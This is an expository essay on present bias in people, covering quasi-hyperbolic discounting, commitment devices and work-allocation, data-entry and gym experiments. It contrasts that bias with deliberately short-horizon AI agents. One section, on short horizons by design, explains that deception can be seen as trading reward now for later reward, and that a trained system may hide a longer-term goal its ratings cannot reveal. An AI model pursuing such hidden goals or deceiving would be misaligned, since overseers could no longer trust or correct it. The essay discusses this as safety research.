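# Human present bias and engineered AI myopia as two kinds of short-sightedness

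## What it means to be short-sighted, for a person and for a machine

Short-sightedness, or myopia, means giving little or no weight to distant consequences. In people it is usually a nuisance. For example, someone plans to start saving next month, then puts it off again when the month arrives. Economists have had formal theories of this since the 1950s. In artificial intelligence, myopia can be a design goal. Some researchers would like to build systems that give weight only to the immediate results of their actions, because such systems seem less likely to pursue long-term goals that nobody gave them.

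A person and a machine can make the same short-sighted choice for different reasons. The person has often planned to do better and failed to follow through, while the machine may never have had a better plan. This difference matters for correcting the choice, because many of the remedies that behavioral economists have found for people rely on the plan the person made earlier.

### Discounting

To discount a future reward is to count it for less than the same reward now. A discount function is the rule that says how much a reward counts for at each delay. The standard rule in economics is exponential discounting, where every period of delay multiplies the value by the same number, δ (delta), which is at most 1. If someone receives a reward u₀ now, u₁ one period from now, u₂ a period after that and so on, the whole stream is worth

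u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, uses the same formula and calls the number the discount factor γ (gamma). It is the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions one justification, which is to imagine an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at every step and does not care what happens afterwards. A γ of 0.9 then means a one-in-ten chance of dying at each step.

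Exponential discounting fits people poorly. The economist David Laibson opens a lecture by offering a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, then a choice between a 15-minute massage in a week and a 20-minute massage in a week and an hour. Choosing the shorter massage today but the longer one next week is inconsistent with exponential discounting, under which an extra hour of waiting reduces value by the same proportion whenever it occurs. Laibson (2010) writes in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* that people with a present bias tend to choose patiently for the future and impatiently for the present.

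Unpleasant things show the same pattern. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the choice is between seven hours of a disagreeable task on April 1 and eight hours of it on April 15. Ask on February 1, they write, and virtually everyone prefers the seven hours. When April 1 comes, most of us would put the work off. (They offer this as an everyday observation and ran no experiment on it.)

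Present bias is extra weight on the current moment over all later ones, beyond steady impatience. The usual way to write it down is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds one number, β (beta), to the exponential formula:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

A reward now counts in full, and the value of a reward t periods away is multiplied by βδᵗ. When β = 1, this is exponential discounting. When β is below 1, all future rewards are reduced by the same extra factor relative to the present, but the discount rate from one future period to the next stays constant.

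*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) introduced the β and δ formula in a model of how much one generation cares about the next. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied it to a single person whose present and future selves want different things. Laibson called it quasi-hyperbolic because it approximates a hyperbola, the curve that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later of people. A simple hyperbola gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1 + d). It captures the same facts, but the β and δ version is much easier to calculate with.

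### One choice, judged twice

Suppose people can choose between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 days. According to Lattimore and Hutter, many say they would wait for the 110, but switch to the 100 when day 30 arrives and they can take the money immediately. For simplicity, let one dollar be one unit of reward.

A person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 has a present bias but no other impatience. She can have 100 on day 30 or 110 later. Today both sums lie in the future, so she multiplies both by 0.7. The 100 counts for 70 and the 110 for 77, and she plans to wait. On day 30 the 100 is available immediately and counts for its full value, while the 110 still counts for 77, so she takes the 100. Neither the offer nor what she knows about it has changed. This switch from preferring the larger, later reward to preferring the smaller, sooner one when it is at hand is called a preference reversal.

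An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 per day compares 100 with 0.9 × 110 = 99 on day 30 and takes the 100. Today it discounts the two sums over 30 and 31 days, to about 4.24 and 4.20. These are in the same ratio, 100 to 99, so the agent prefers the 100 at both dates. It is more impatient than the person, who at least meant to wait, but it never changes its mind. With a γ of 0.95 it prefers the 110 at both dates, since 0.95 × 110 is 104.5, so changing γ affects how patient an exponential agent is but not whether it sticks to its plans.

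The extreme case is γ = 0. On day 30 this agent takes the 100, because a reward even one day away is worth nothing to it. Today it is indifferent between the two sums, since both are worth nothing to it. If it had to write down a plan today, it might write "wait" and then take the 100 on day 30, but it would not be reversing an earlier preference.

An agent is time-consistent if it keeps to its earlier plan unless it learns something new. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz imagined someone who draws up the best possible spending plan and is free to reconsider it later, when his income and circumstances have turned out exactly as he expected. Strotz proved that if the discount on a reward depends on how far off it is, this person will in general follow the plan only if he discounts at a constant rate, known as exponential discounting.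 Under a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so in 1957 he would still choose to divide his spending between those two years as he had planned.

This fails with a present bias. Today the 100 and the 110 both have a weight of 0.7, but on day 30 the 100 has a weight of 1 while the 110 still has a weight of 0.7.

### Knowing about it, and doing something about it

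Economists model a person with a present bias as a series of selves, one for each day, each controlling only that day's choice. This model does not specify what today's self believes about the later ones, and O'Donoghue and Rabin consider two extreme assumptions. A naive agent expects its future selves to want what it wants now, so it does not foresee its own preference reversals. A sophisticated agent foresees them exactly and plans around them.

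*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a simulated town to study how to infer people's preferences from their choices. Two characters there show the difference between naive and sophisticated agents. Alice and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian cafe, and both have a weakness for donuts. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path, which runs past a donut shop, and goes in once she is close to it. Beth, who is sophisticated, predicts that she would do the same on that path, so she takes a longer route.

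Alice and Beth are computer programs that differ only in the delay they use to predict their own later choices. Each needs these predictions to plan ahead. Alice uses the delays as they look from today. Beth sets the delay to zero, which is what it will be when the choice arrives. A programmer can therefore build a machine with a present bias, including one that takes that bias into account. In this model, sophistication is just an accurate forecast of one's own behavior and doesn't require any inner life.

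If the person with β = 0.7 is sophisticated but has no way to commit herself in advance, she correctly predicts that she will take the 100 dollars on day 30, but the prediction alone does not get her the 110. Strotz called adjusting to such a forecast consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those you will actually follow. He distinguished it from precommitment, where you change what your later self is able or willing to do.

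An agent can precommit with a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalizes its own later choices. In the example, the person could ask the payer to cancel the 100-dollar option. Today the 110 is worth 77 to her and the 100 is worth 70, so she would pay up to 7 dollars today for the cancellation. She could instead sign a contract that fines her for taking the 100. Any fine over 23 dollars, due when she takes the money, would be enough, because 100 minus the fine would then be less than 77.

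A naive agent wouldn't want either arrangement, because it expects to wait anyway. The exponential agent with γ = 0.9 wouldn't pay for one either, because it already does what it planned. This is why O'Donoghue and Rabin describe commitment devices as "smoking guns". If people accept a loss only to stop themselves from choosing certain options later, time-consistent preferences can't explain it. Their examples include alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, savings schemes that hold a member's money until December.

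Laibson argues that any asset that is hard to sell works as a commitment device. He counts over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that US households held at the end of 1994 as illiquid in this sense, much of it in pensions and houses. But people also buy houses to live in, and Laibson grants that there are sometimes other reasons to hold illiquid assets, so the figure is a better measure of how much commitment is available than of how much people seek out. Strotz asked why people don't bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, since someone who does not know what next year will bring has a good reason to keep options open, even if that means facing some temptation.

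O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. People sign up for commitment devices, but they also keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lacked today. Someone can know that she has a present bias and still underestimate how strong it is.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that whether a sophisticated agent does better than a naive one depends on the task. Sophistication helps when the effort comes first and the reward later, as with writing a paper, but it can hurt when the reward comes first. Suppose a person with β = 0.7 can collect a sum once, and the sum grows from 100 dollars on day 1 to 125 on day 2 and 160 on day 3. On day 1 the naive person compares 100 with 0.7 × 160 = 112 and decides to wait for the 160. On day 2 she compares 125 with 112 and takes the 125. The sophisticated person knows on day 1 that she would give in on day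 2, so she compares 100 with 0.7 × 125 = 87.5 and takes the 100. She ends up with 25 dollars less than the naive person. She would do better if she could commit on day 1 to waiting until day 3.

### Short horizons by design

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the system, or agent, takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. An episode is a run of steps with a beginning and an end, such as one game of chess, and the next episode normally starts afresh. The training objective is the quantity that the training process adjusts the agent to increase, usually some sum of rewards over time. Whoever writes the objective therefore decides how far into the future rewards count.

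There are three common ways to keep that reach short. A one-step agent maximizes only the reward of its current action, which is the case γ = 0 from above. (The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes such an agent as having a "time discount rate of zero", but to an economist that would mean no discounting at all, so future rewards would count fully.) A fixed-episode agent counts all rewards up to a set end date and none after it. A moving-horizon planner always looks the same number of steps ahead, so its horizon moves forward as it acts. Game programs that search a fixed number of moves deep work this way.

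All three treat the choice between 100 and 110 dollars differently from the person with a present bias. The one-step agent takes the 100 on day 30, as before. A fixed-episode agent whose episode ends on day 30 plans to take the 100 and does so, because the 110 falls outside the episode. If the episode ends on day 31 or later, it plans to wait and does so. A moving-horizon planner that looks 30 days ahead plans today to take the 100, because the 110 is one day beyond its horizon. Tomorrow both are within the horizon, so it plans to wait. Its plan changes, as the person's did, but toward patience.

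Strotz had already distinguished between weighting a future event by its date and weighting it by how far off it is. The weight a person gives to drinking champagne next September 26, he wrote, may depend on how far off that date is or on the fact that it is their birthday. The weight changes as the date approaches in the first case but not in the second. A fixed-episode agent weights rewards by their date, while a moving-horizon planner weights them by how far off they are. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the fixed-episode agent is time-consistent and the moving-horizon planner is not.

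Designers want a short horizon because an agent that gains nothing from later steps has no incentive to influence them. For example, a one-step agent whose task is to imitate a human would not give the human an easy plan now to make the human easier to imitate later. *Open Problems with Myopia* applies the same reasoning to deception, which one can view as giving up reward now for more reward later.

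The drawback of engineered myopia is that the agent has no incentive to prepare for later steps, even when its users need it to. One proposal is to have an overseer supply the foresight by giving an immediate approval reward based on how useful each action looks for the future.

The goal a system learns, and pursues after training, can differ from its training objective. Suppose training rewards a system only for how well a user rates its current answer. The trained system might seek only a good rating for that answer. It might also have learned a longer-term goal that happened to produce well-rated answers throughout training, and people could not tell from the ratings alone which goal it had learned. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "reward" for what the training environment gives and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximize, and argues that myopic training might produce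 myopic thinking but is not sufficient for it. So people have to study the trained system to find out whether setting γ = 0 in the training code produced a one-step agent.

β is a different sort of number again. Nobody wrote it into anyone. Economists estimate it from what people choose, and no one can reset it to 1. People who want to act more patiently have to work around it, and the devices they use for this were made with a particular kind of agent in mind, one whose plans and actions come apart and who may or may not see it coming. An AI with a short horizon may be nothing like that. The thing to ask of each remedy, then, is whether it needs an agent that disagrees with itself, an agent that knows it does, both, or neither.

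## Students who put off work they had planned to do

To find out whether people stick to their plans, an experimenter has to record the plan, wait, and then offer the same choice again. Until recently, most experiments on impatience instead asked people in a single sitting to choose between sums of money at various dates. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) asked people to make choices about work rather than money, and offered them the same choices again later.

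### Seven weeks of Greek letters and Tetris

In February 2012 the three economists recruited 102 people, mostly undergraduates, through a laboratory at UC Berkeley. The study used two tedious jobs. In one, participants copied rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters by clicking on an on-screen keyboard, and each row copied with 80 percent accuracy counted as one task. In the other, a task meant clearing four rows in a simple version of Tetris. A task in either job took a little under a minute.

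In Week 1, each student split tasks between Week 2 and Week 3. In Week 2, the students made the split again without seeing their earlier answers, on the same day the first batch was due. They could do up to 50 tasks at the earlier date and move any number of these to the later date, at five different exchange rates. A student who put off all 50 had to do 100 a week later at the worst rate and 33 at the best.

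Each student made 20 allocations, one for each combination of five rates, two jobs and two weeks. The experimenters drew one of the 20 at random and the student had to carry it out, so any allocation could determine the student's actual work. The draw had a 10 percent chance of picking an allocation from Week 1 and a 90 percent chance of picking one from Week 2.

Pay did not depend on how students split the work between dates. Those who completed everything got 100 dollars in Week 7 and the others got 10, so students were deciding only when to do the work. Each week also began with ten compulsory tasks of each job, which meant that students could not avoid logging in by moving all the work to one date, and that they had just been reminded of what the tasks were like before deciding.

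The main analysis covers 80 of the 90 people who finished the study. It leaves out one student whose choices were lost to a computer error and nine who did not respond to the exchange rates in at least one week. Including those nine hardly changes the results.

### What changed in a week

A week ahead, the students assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the earlier date. When that date came, they assigned 24.12, which is 9.3 percent fewer, or about two minutes less work. The average fell at all five exchange rates.

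To estimate β, Augenblick and colleagues assume that each extra task on a given day is more unpleasant than the one before. They estimate how quickly the unpleasantness grows from how students respond to the exchange rates, and β from the difference between the two weeks. They estimate β at 0.888 and δ at 1.000, which means no steady impatience over the week.

The estimated cost of doing e tasks on one day is (e + 10) to the power 1.589, where the 10 stands for the compulsory tasks. Take a student with exactly these values who can trade tasks one for one. A week ahead she plans 25 tasks for each date. On the day, she counts next week's unpleasantness at 0.888 of its full value, so her best split is the one where

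(tasks today + 10)^0.589 = 0.888 × (tasks next week + 10)^0.589

With 50 tasks in total, this gives about 21.5 today and 28.5 next week. She does not put off everything, because next week's pile becomes more unpleasant as it grows.

The economists estimated a separate β for each person and found that 56 percent were present-biased, while 29 percent had the opposite bias and tended to take on more work on the day than they had planned.

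### Why work is a cleaner test than money

The same students also divided 20 dollars between dates three or six weeks apart, and the experimenters paid any immediate share in cash. These choices showed almost no present bias. The estimate of β was 0.974 using all the choices and 0.988 using only those with a three-week delay, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. A student's β for money was also practically uncorrelated with her β for work.

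The choice between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars next month makes the arithmetic easy, but it is not a very good test of patience. Models of discounting are about when people enjoy or suffer something, and people don't have to spend money when they receive it. Someone can choose the 110 dollars and borrow to spend tonight, or take the 100 dollars and save it. If she thinks this way, her choice depends on the interest rates she can get and doesn't measure her patience.

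Trust is another problem. A promised payment might never arrive, so a person who takes cash now may just be cautious. Augenblick and colleagues cite several earlier experiments that made later payments as reliable and as easy to collect as immediate ones. In those experiments, the average inconsistency over money almost disappeared.

Students can't borrow or save transcribed rows of Greek, and both the student and the experimenter know exactly when she does the work. But a student can skip her laundry or homework to make room for the tasks, and Augenblick and colleagues accept that this could bias their estimates.

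### Commitment, as long as it was free

Weeks 4 to 6 repeated the first three weeks with one addition. Before making the early allocation, a week ahead of the work, students could choose to give it a 90 percent chance of counting instead of 10 percent. This option is a commitment device, although it binds only with high probability.

When commitment was free, 47 of the 80 students (59 percent) chose it. Most students wouldn't give up 25 cents for either option. When commitment cost 25 cents, 91 percent preferred to stay flexible, and when flexibility cost 25 cents, 90 percent preferred commitment.

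The 59 percent who chose to commit is not far from what coin flips would produce, but these students had tended to put off more work than the others. In the first three weeks, before the offer, they cut their planned work by an average of 3.58 tasks when the day came, compared with 0.89 for the others. The estimated β was 0.835 for those who committed and 0.965 for those who did not, and the second figure is not clearly different from 1.

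This link depends somewhat on how present bias is measured. A student's estimated β predicts whether she will commit, but a yes-or-no label for present bias, with a cutoff at β = 0.99, predicts it significantly only when the data from the later weeks are added.

The low price is also hard to interpret. With only two minutes of work at stake, even a student who perfectly foresaw her own reversal would have had little reason to pay much, and Augenblick and colleagues are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the price. The experiment therefore does not show whether these students would have paid to prevent a reversal that mattered more to them.

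### Were the students just too optimistic?

Students could produce all these numbers without their preferences reversing. A student might always believe that next week will be quiet. In Week 1, she expects both work dates to be quiet, so she splits the tasks evenly. Week 2 then turns out to be hectic while she still expects Week 3 to be quiet, so she moves some of the work to Week 3. She counts as time-consistent, because she changed her plan after learning that her forecast was wrong. The same is true of a student who finds the tasks more tiring than she expected.

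The design addresses some of this. The compulsory tasks gave students recent experience of the work before each decision. Few students were short of time on the day. They made their choices about eight hours before the midnight deadline on average, and only 8 of the 80 ever had less than two hours left.

Augenblick and colleagues also argue that if students had changed their minds about how quickly the work becomes unpleasant, they would have moved tasks earlier at some exchange rates and later at others. But the average student did less on the day at every rate. The economists also simulated students who were unsure how unpleasant the work would be. This uncertainty generally raised the estimate of β, which made the students look less present-biased than they were.

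The better argument comes from the commitment choices. A student who expects to learn something new should want to stay flexible, and an optimist sees nothing to guard against. Neither has a reason to commit in advance, yet the students who had cut their work the most were the most likely to commit. Optimism alone is therefore a poor explanation for the students who committed. The choices are weaker evidence about the 33 students who stayed flexible, but those students had hardly changed their plans.

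### How large is β?

The published version, *Working over Time* (2015), reaches the same conclusions about work, money and commitment. It estimates β for work at 0.89 in both the main experiment and a replication, according to Reddinger's *Temptation* (2025).

Other experiments on work give similar averages. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used the same kind of allocation choice. The estimates average about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work.

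They also found signs of selective reporting. The less precise studies tended to report stronger present bias, as one would expect if some imprecise studies with the opposite result were never published. Two corrections for this put β for work at 0.90 and 0.93, while a third puts it at 0.99, which is indistinguishable from no bias. With only nine studies of work in the sample, it is hard to say which correction to believe. Reddinger cites a broader meta-analysis by Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), which covers twelve studies of work and puts β at 0.82.

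All of these averages could be too close to 1 for another reason. In the Berkeley experiment, each choice a student made on the day had only a 9 percent chance of being the one she had to carry out. An immediate reward may be tempting partly because it is certain, and a small chance of one may be much less tempting. Reddinger describes a 1995 experiment with imaginary money in which 82 percent of people preferred 50 dollars now to 55 dollars in four weeks. When both sums had only a 50 percent chance of being paid, 39 percent preferred the earlier one.

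Reddinger tested this with real work, asking online workers to divide 360 small counting tasks between one Wednesday and the next. They chose a division on the Monday before the first Wednesday, then chose again on that Wednesday. The workers were in groups that differed in what they knew when they made the second choice. In total, 180 workers completed the study.

| What workers knew on the day | Chance that a given choice counted | Estimated β (standard error) |
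|---|---|---|
| Neither which day's choices would count nor the exchange rate | 10% | 0.895 (0.058) |
| That the choices of that day would count | 20% | 0.775 (0.128) |
| The exchange rate | 50% | 0.336 (0.213) |
| Both | 100% | 0.281 (0.190) |

A β of 0.281 means that workers gave the present about 3.6 times as much weight as the future. The estimate is rough, with a standard error that allows for anything from about zero to 0.65, partly because each worker who knew the exchange rate contributed only two usable choices. Most of the drop also appears at a 50 percent chance, so full certainty may not be what matters, and knowing the exchange rate in advance might explain part of the drop. But even a β of 0.65 would mean a much stronger bias than the usual 0.89.

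Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, found by contrast that people tended to do work early rather than put it off. They borrowed a task from the Berkeley study, but their participants had to do all the work on a single day and chose each day between "today" and "not today". When there were two possible days, people did the work at the first opportunity in 78 percent of cases. They did so in 52 percent of the cases where waiting would have meant less work. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can fit these results only if β is above 1.

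Of the 82 participants, 50 were time-consistent in every test. This result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because 29 of those 50 did the work on the first day whenever they could, so they had no later plan to abandon. Still, it contrasts with O'Donoghue and Rabin's expectation that most people would put off seven hours of unpleasant work when April 1 came.

One likely reason for the difference is that the Berkeley students could split their work while these participants could not. Augenblick and colleagues had warned that people may want to get a single painful experience over with. Freeman and Laughren argue against dread of the task as the explanation, because a model with enough dread to fit their data would wrongly predict that the Berkeley students also rushed to finish early. They suggest that people may like to get tasks started. Either way, a β estimated from one kind of task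 may poorly predict what the same person does with another.

### When the difference from steady impatience shows

Someone who saw only the Berkeley students' Week 2 choices could not have told whether they were present-biased. The student in the worked example chose 21.5 tasks for that day and 28.5 for the next week. A student with no present bias who steadily discounts by a factor of 0.888 per week would make the same choice. Only their Week 1 choices distinguish the two, because the steady discounter would have chosen the same split then.

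*When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that encourages someone to do daily physical therapy. The person wants the long-term benefit but may choose a more immediate reward, such as watching television. The app can send a reminder, for example that therapy will let her return to a favorite sport, and in the model this makes her more far-sighted for one step. To time these reminders, the app has to predict when she would otherwise give up.

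The simulated person discounts hyperbolically, with weight 1/(1 + kt) on a reward t steps away, where a larger k means more impatience. Planning with a hyperbola takes a lot of computation, so Moore and colleagues ask whether the app could treat her as an exponential discounter instead. They prove that with the right discount factor γ, the app never misses a reminder that she needs, although it sometimes sends one that she doesn't. In the proof, the app assumes that its reminders are as effective as possible. One such γ, already familiar in economics, is e⁻ᵏ. They derive another that leads to fewer unnecessary reminders.

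The choice between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31 shows why this works. On day 30, the hyperbolic person, with k = 0.2 per day, values the 110 at 110/1.2, or about 92, and takes the 100. The exponential stand-in, with γ = e⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.82, values the 110 at about 90 and also takes the 100. Thirty days earlier, the person values the two sums at 100/7 ≈ 14.3 and 110/7.2 ≈ 15.3, so she plans to wait, while the stand-in already prefers the 100. The stand-in therefore gets her plan wrong, but it correctly predicts her lapse, which is what an app that only sends reminders needs to predict.

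In simulations where the app also had to learn how its surroundings worked, the exponential model did better than the hyperbolic one, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted their valuations more accurately, but the app using it more often failed to send reminders they needed. This shows that a more accurate model of someone's discounting doesn't always lead to better help. The simulations used small artificial environments and no human participants, so they provide little evidence of how well such an app would work for real patients.

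The difference also matters when someone offers a commitment device. The steadily impatient student planned 21.5 tasks for Week 2 all along, but the present-biased student had planned 25, and a week ahead she would prefer to be held to that number.

A fixed-episode agent in the students' place would keep to its first allocation if its episode ran until Week 7, it did not discount within the episode, and it found the work as burdensome as the students did. In Week 1, with tasks traded one for one between dates, it would assign 25 to each date. In Week 2 it would still weigh work on each date equally, so it would assign 25 to each again unless it had learned something new about the work. It would be indifferent to a free commitment device, so 25 cents would be enough to make it take or decline one.

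If the agent's episode ends on the evening of the Week 2 session, neither the work in Week 3 nor the 100 dollars in Week 7 counts for anything, so the agent moves all 50 tasks to Week 3, even when that doubles them to 100. It neglects the future far more than the average student did. But because it makes the same allocation in Week 1 and Week 2, the comparison that revealed the students' present bias would give it a β of 1, meaning no present bias.

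## Workers and gym members who accepted contracts that could only cost them money

Most of the Berkeley students liked commitment when it was free, but few would pay 25 cents for it. This result doesn't settle how well people know that they will act against their plans. Researchers can test this by offering a contract that can lower a person's pay but never raise it. Economists call such a contract dominated because the ordinary contract always pays at least as much.

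As with other commitment devices, neither a time-consistent worker nor a naive one sees any use for the contract, because both expect a penalty for low output to add only the risk of losing money on a bad day. Only a worker who expects to slack off, and would rather not, can gain from a penalty that pushes her to work harder later. Accepting the contract therefore looks like evidence of both present bias and awareness of it. Refusing it is much less informative, because the worker may be time-consistent or naive, or she may know her weakness well but fear bad luck more.

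### Targets in a data-entry office

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, offered a contract that could only cost workers money to full-time staff at a data-entry firm in Mysore, India, during a 13-month experiment. The workers typed information from scanned images and earned 0.03 rupees for each accurate field, plus a small fee for showing up. They averaged about 5,300 fields a day. On randomly chosen days they could set a target. If they reached it, they earned the usual rate, but if they missed it, they earned half that rate on everything they had typed that day. They could keep the ordinary contract by choosing a target of zero.

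The penalty makes the last fields before the target very valuable. Under the ordinary contract, going from 5,900 fields to 6,000 earns a worker 3 more rupees. With a target of 6,000, she earns 88.5 rupees at 5,900 fields and 180 at 6,000, so the same hundred fields are worth 91.5 rupees.

Workers who were present set a target above zero 36 percent of the time, or 28 percent if absences count as refusals. Sixteen percent of workers never set one, while a quarter did so at least 60 percent of the times they could. Having the option raised output by about 2 percent on average. Since workers often declined it, this implies a gain of about 6 percent when they accepted.

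Kaur and colleagues later raised the piece rate by a third on some days, and output rose by 11 percent. At that ratio, it would take an 18 percent raise to get the 6 percent increase in output. They infer that workers gave wages at least 18 percent more weight, relative to effort, when choosing the contract than when doing the work. In the β and δ model, this means 1/β is at least 1.18, so β is at most about 0.85.

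Workers chose their targets sensibly. They missed only 2.6 percent of the targets they chose, against 9 to 14 percent of those the experimenters imposed on other days, and the imposed targets did not significantly raise their earnings. The extra output alone doesn't show that workers knew what they were doing, because the higher imposed targets also raised output. A worker who had set a target by mistake would probably have typed more too.

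### Who wanted the targets

The better evidence of self-awareness comes from paydays. The firm paid everyone weekly, but the experimenters randomly assigned each worker a Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday payday. Workers produced 8 percent more at the end of their pay week than at the start.

In principle, steady impatience could explain this, since wages are worth more to an impatient worker when they are closer. But it would take a discount rate of about 4 percent a day, at which a rupee a year away is worth less than a millionth of a rupee now. (The β and δ model doesn't fit well either. It predicts a jump on payday itself, and output rose gradually through the week, as it would under a hyperbola.)

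Naive and sophisticated workers should both speed up before payday, but only sophisticated workers should want a target. If present bias causes both effects and some workers know they have it, the workers who speed up most should also choose targets most often. As predicted, workers with an above-average payday effect were 14 percentage points more likely to set a target, and having the option raised their output by 9 percent.

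At first, workers with large and small payday effects chose targets about equally often. After two months, those with large effects chose them 21 percentage points more often, mostly because workers who had little use for targets had stopped setting them. The payday effect did not shrink with experience, so workers seem to have learned whether the contract helped them without becoming less biased.

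One prediction failed. Someone with a hyperbolic discount function should want a higher target the evening before work than on the morning itself, when the temptation is closer, but on average workers chose about the same targets at both times. Kaur and colleagues suggest that uncertainty discouraged workers from choosing higher targets in the evening, because they learned only in the morning how fast the office network was running. Workers whose computers were less sensitive to the network did choose targets more often in the evening. The explanation is reasonable, but the economists arrived at it after seeing the result.

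### Gym members who agreed to go more and to go less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give reasons to doubt that accepting a penalty reveals self-awareness. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between 80 dollars with no conditions and 80 dollars only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more than the first and might pay nothing, yet 49 percent chose it. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64 percent chose the conditional payment, and when it was 16 visits, 32 percent did.

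The economists also offered the opposite contract, which paid 80 dollars only if the member stayed below the threshold. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. Among people who took the contract to go more, nearly half also took the contract to go less at the same threshold. Someone may want an incentive to go more, or conceivably to go less, but no plan gives them a reason to accept both, so accepting the first contract does not by itself show a demand for self-control.

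Carrera and colleagues propose that people judge unfamiliar contracts with a good deal of error, or feel some pressure to say yes to an offer. Either could make the same people accept both contracts. Misreading is not a good explanation, because members who expected to visit the gym frequently could tell the two contracts apart. They thought they were likely to meet the first and unlikely to meet the second. About 95 percent of them also answered two basic arithmetic questions correctly.

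Errors don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. If only 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, 4.5 percent want it and take it, and another 9.5 percent take it by mistake. The experimenter sees 14 percent demand, most of it from people who don't want the contract.

The gym study also measured self-awareness in a way that lets errors average out. Suppose a member expects to visit 8 times and someone offers to raise her reward by a dollar per visit. If she is time-consistent, the raise is worth about 8 dollars to her, plus a little for any extra visits. If she would pay 10, most of the other 2 dollars presumably reflects the value she places on getting herself to go. By a cautious version of this measure, members valued each additional visit at 1.78 dollars beyond what the reward itself was worth to them, so on average they knew they had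 a problem. But members who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were only about 2 percentage points more likely to take a commitment contract.

Making people more aware of their overoptimism about attendance reduced demand for the contracts, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the usual interpretation. Some members saw a graph of their past visits, estimated their weekly average, and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered their forecasts and roughly tripled the value they placed on changing their behavior, but it cut take-up of the contracts to go more by 8 percentage points.

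This makes sense if members might fail. A member who thinks she has a 90 percent chance of reaching 12 visits expects the contract to cost her 8 dollars on average. If she lowers her estimate to 60 percent, the expected cost rises to 32 dollars. When she learns about her weakness, she has more reason to want help, but she also learns that this contract will probably be expensive. Some members had apparently accepted because they overestimated their chances of reaching 12 visits.

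### What defenders of commitment can say

The Mysore workers knew their contract much better than the gym members knew theirs. They trained for about two weeks, worked under both kinds of contract before choosing between them, and then chose repeatedly for months. The gym members decided in a single online session. In Mysore, too, early take-up was a poor guide to which workers needed a target, so an experiment that stopped after the first few weeks might have produced results much like the gym study's. With experience, demand became concentrated among the workers with large payday effects, which random error can't easily explain. But Kaur and colleagues never offered a contract to type less, so we don't know how many of their workers would have accepted that as well.

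Just over half of the members who took a contract to go more refused the one to go less, and defenders can also argue that these people seem to have really wanted to commit. However, Carrera and colleagues found no positive link with the value placed on behavior change in this group either.

A third reply is that too little commitment may do more harm than too much. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) paid people 50 cents for each row of blurry Greek letters they copied correctly, while YouTube videos played in pop-up windows and appeared below the task. Participants could offer up to a dollar to have the videos removed. A higher offer only raised the chance of removal, so 94 percent still faced the videos, and the economists could compare participants' offers with what the distraction cost them.

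Forty percent offered to pay something. If only lost earnings are counted, 19 percent of those who faced the videos had offered too much and 48 percent too little, and the total loss from offering too little was nearly five times the loss from offering too much. This calculation leaves out the strain of resisting the videos, which may have been worth paying to avoid. The result supports the view that people often need more commitment than they ask for, but it also confirms that some people who ask for it don't need it.

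Someone who reliably wants commitment may not expect her willpower to fail. In the experiments in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people who often committed in advance to a task requiring effort also tended to commit to one requiring patience, a pattern that pure error would not produce. But a model in which they were trying to increase their motivation fit their choices better than one in which they were guarding against a lapse. An animal can also choose commitment without insight into its own weakness, as the pigeons in the next section show.

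### A penalty too weak to work

O'Donoghue and Rabin suspected that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Economists describe this mixture with a second number, the β a person believes she will have in the future. It is 1 for a naive person, the true β for a sophisticated one, and somewhere in between for a partly naive one.

The person from the earlier example, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, can have 100 dollars on day 30 or 110 on day 31. She can agree in advance to pay a fine if she takes the 100. She knows an emergency might, with small probability, force her to take the money early, so she wants the smallest fine, in whole dollars, that would otherwise make her wait for the 110.

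Suppose she believes her β will be 0.85. On day 30, she predicts, the 110 will count for 0.85 × 110 = 93.50, which is less than 100, and she expects to take the 100 unless she commits herself in advance. A fine of 7 dollars would reduce the 100 to 93, just below 93.50, so she agrees to one. On day 30 there is no emergency, but the 110 counts for only 77. She takes the 100, pays the fine and is left with 93.

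| Her believed β (true β = 0.7) | Fine she signs up for | What she does on day 30 | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | None | Takes the 100 | 100 dollars |
| 0.85 (partly naive) | 7 dollars | Takes the 100 and pays the fine | 93 dollars |
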